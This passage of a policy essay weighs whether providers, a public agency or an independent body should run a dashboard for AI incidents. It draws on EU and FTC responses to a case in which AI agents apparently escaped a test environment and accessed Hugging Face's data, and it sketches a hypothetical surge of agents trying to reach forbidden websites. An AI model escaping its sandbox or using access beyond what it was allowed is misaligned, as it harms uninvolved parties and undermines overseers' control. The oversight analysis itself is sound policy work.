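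The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think it does not cover the incidents. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The lawyers have a point about the text, but an exemption for research makes most sense when the research stays in the laboratory, and here the agents' access to Hugging Face's data had real consequences for a company that had taken no part in the test.

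The American inquiry is broader. On 30 September a senior FTC official described an industry-wide investigation into the dangers that AI might pose to consumers, as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to the Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

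The FTC issued its demands 95 days after the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and it was still reading replies on day 148. That is too slow to contain an intrusion. The inquiries can still be worthwhile, because they may establish what went wrong and the prospect of a fine encourages other companies to secure their tests. But they show how much time an authority loses if it has to begin by asking what data exist. Austin's task force, by contrast, received hospital admissions data every day and had decided months earlier how it would respond.

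Britain wants countries to agree on common principles first. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could matter most for a dashboard. If governments agreed on what counts as an incident and what to divide the number of incidents by, their figures would be comparable. The compact is only a proposal so far, and an agreement of this kind would not by itself let anyone inspect a model or switch one off.

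### Who should run an AI dashboard

Providers, a public agency or an independent body could each run a dashboard for AI systems. They differ in what data they can get, whom they depend on and how fast they can respond.

| Operator | Access to data | Independence | Speed | Pandemic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Full records of their own services, but not of rivals' services or private copies of open-weight models | Low, since they sell the product | Can detect and stop a problem within minutes or hours | German hospitals reporting their own free beds |
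| Public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand, from every company it covers | Independent of the companies, but open to political pressure | Months if it requests data case by case; potentially daily with a permanent feed | Austin's task force, the Robert Koch Institute |
| Independent body | What companies agree to share, public reports and its own tests | High, if its money doesn't come from the companies | Quick to publish, but cannot order anyone to act | Johns Hopkins |

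Providers already do most of the monitoring, and in the United States they may keep much of the responsibility. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House the day before the FTC's investigation became public. An advantage of self-regulation is that the people who see an alert can also stop the system. But a company's own dashboard cannot compare it with its rivals, and the company decides which bad news to show.

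An independent body has more credibility and can start quickly, as Johns Hopkins did when it put its map online within a day. Outsiders can also improve a company's own search, as when Anthropic found the incident it had missed while assembling records for METR. But an independent body depends on others' willingness to share data, and governments can put pressure on it. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names the evaluator alongside the two companies in the American inquiry. The FTC may only want to learn what METR knows, but a company might still hesitate to share an embarrassing record with an evaluator if the record could then reach a prosecutor.

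A public agency seems the best choice to own the dashboard, provided the other two keep part of the work. An agency can require the same indicator from every provider, combine the results with police or hospital statistics, and keep the dashboard running after public interest fades. The EU's AI Office is the closest existing candidate, since it already receives reports of serious incidents and has powers to act on them. It would need providers to send counts and usage totals regularly, instead of making one-off requests for them. The FTC would need a new mandate from Congress to do the same.

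The case against a public agency is that governments have also shaped figures, as Russia's count of COVID-19 deaths shows, and that few agencies can hire enough people who understand the models. Both are reasons to let an independent body audit random samples and publish its findings without the agency's approval. Providers would calculate the agreed indicators on their own computers and share only the totals, so private conversations would stay with the providers.

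That division of labour could let a warning spread quickly. Suppose attempts by agents to reach forbidden websites triple overnight at one provider. An engineer with written authority cuts off the agents' internet access within the hour, and the provider informs the agency the same day. The agency then checks the figures of every other company that uses the same testing partner and tells those companies what to look for. The auditor later examines a sample of the records, including some from before the alarm, to see whether the first signs came earlier than the provider reported.
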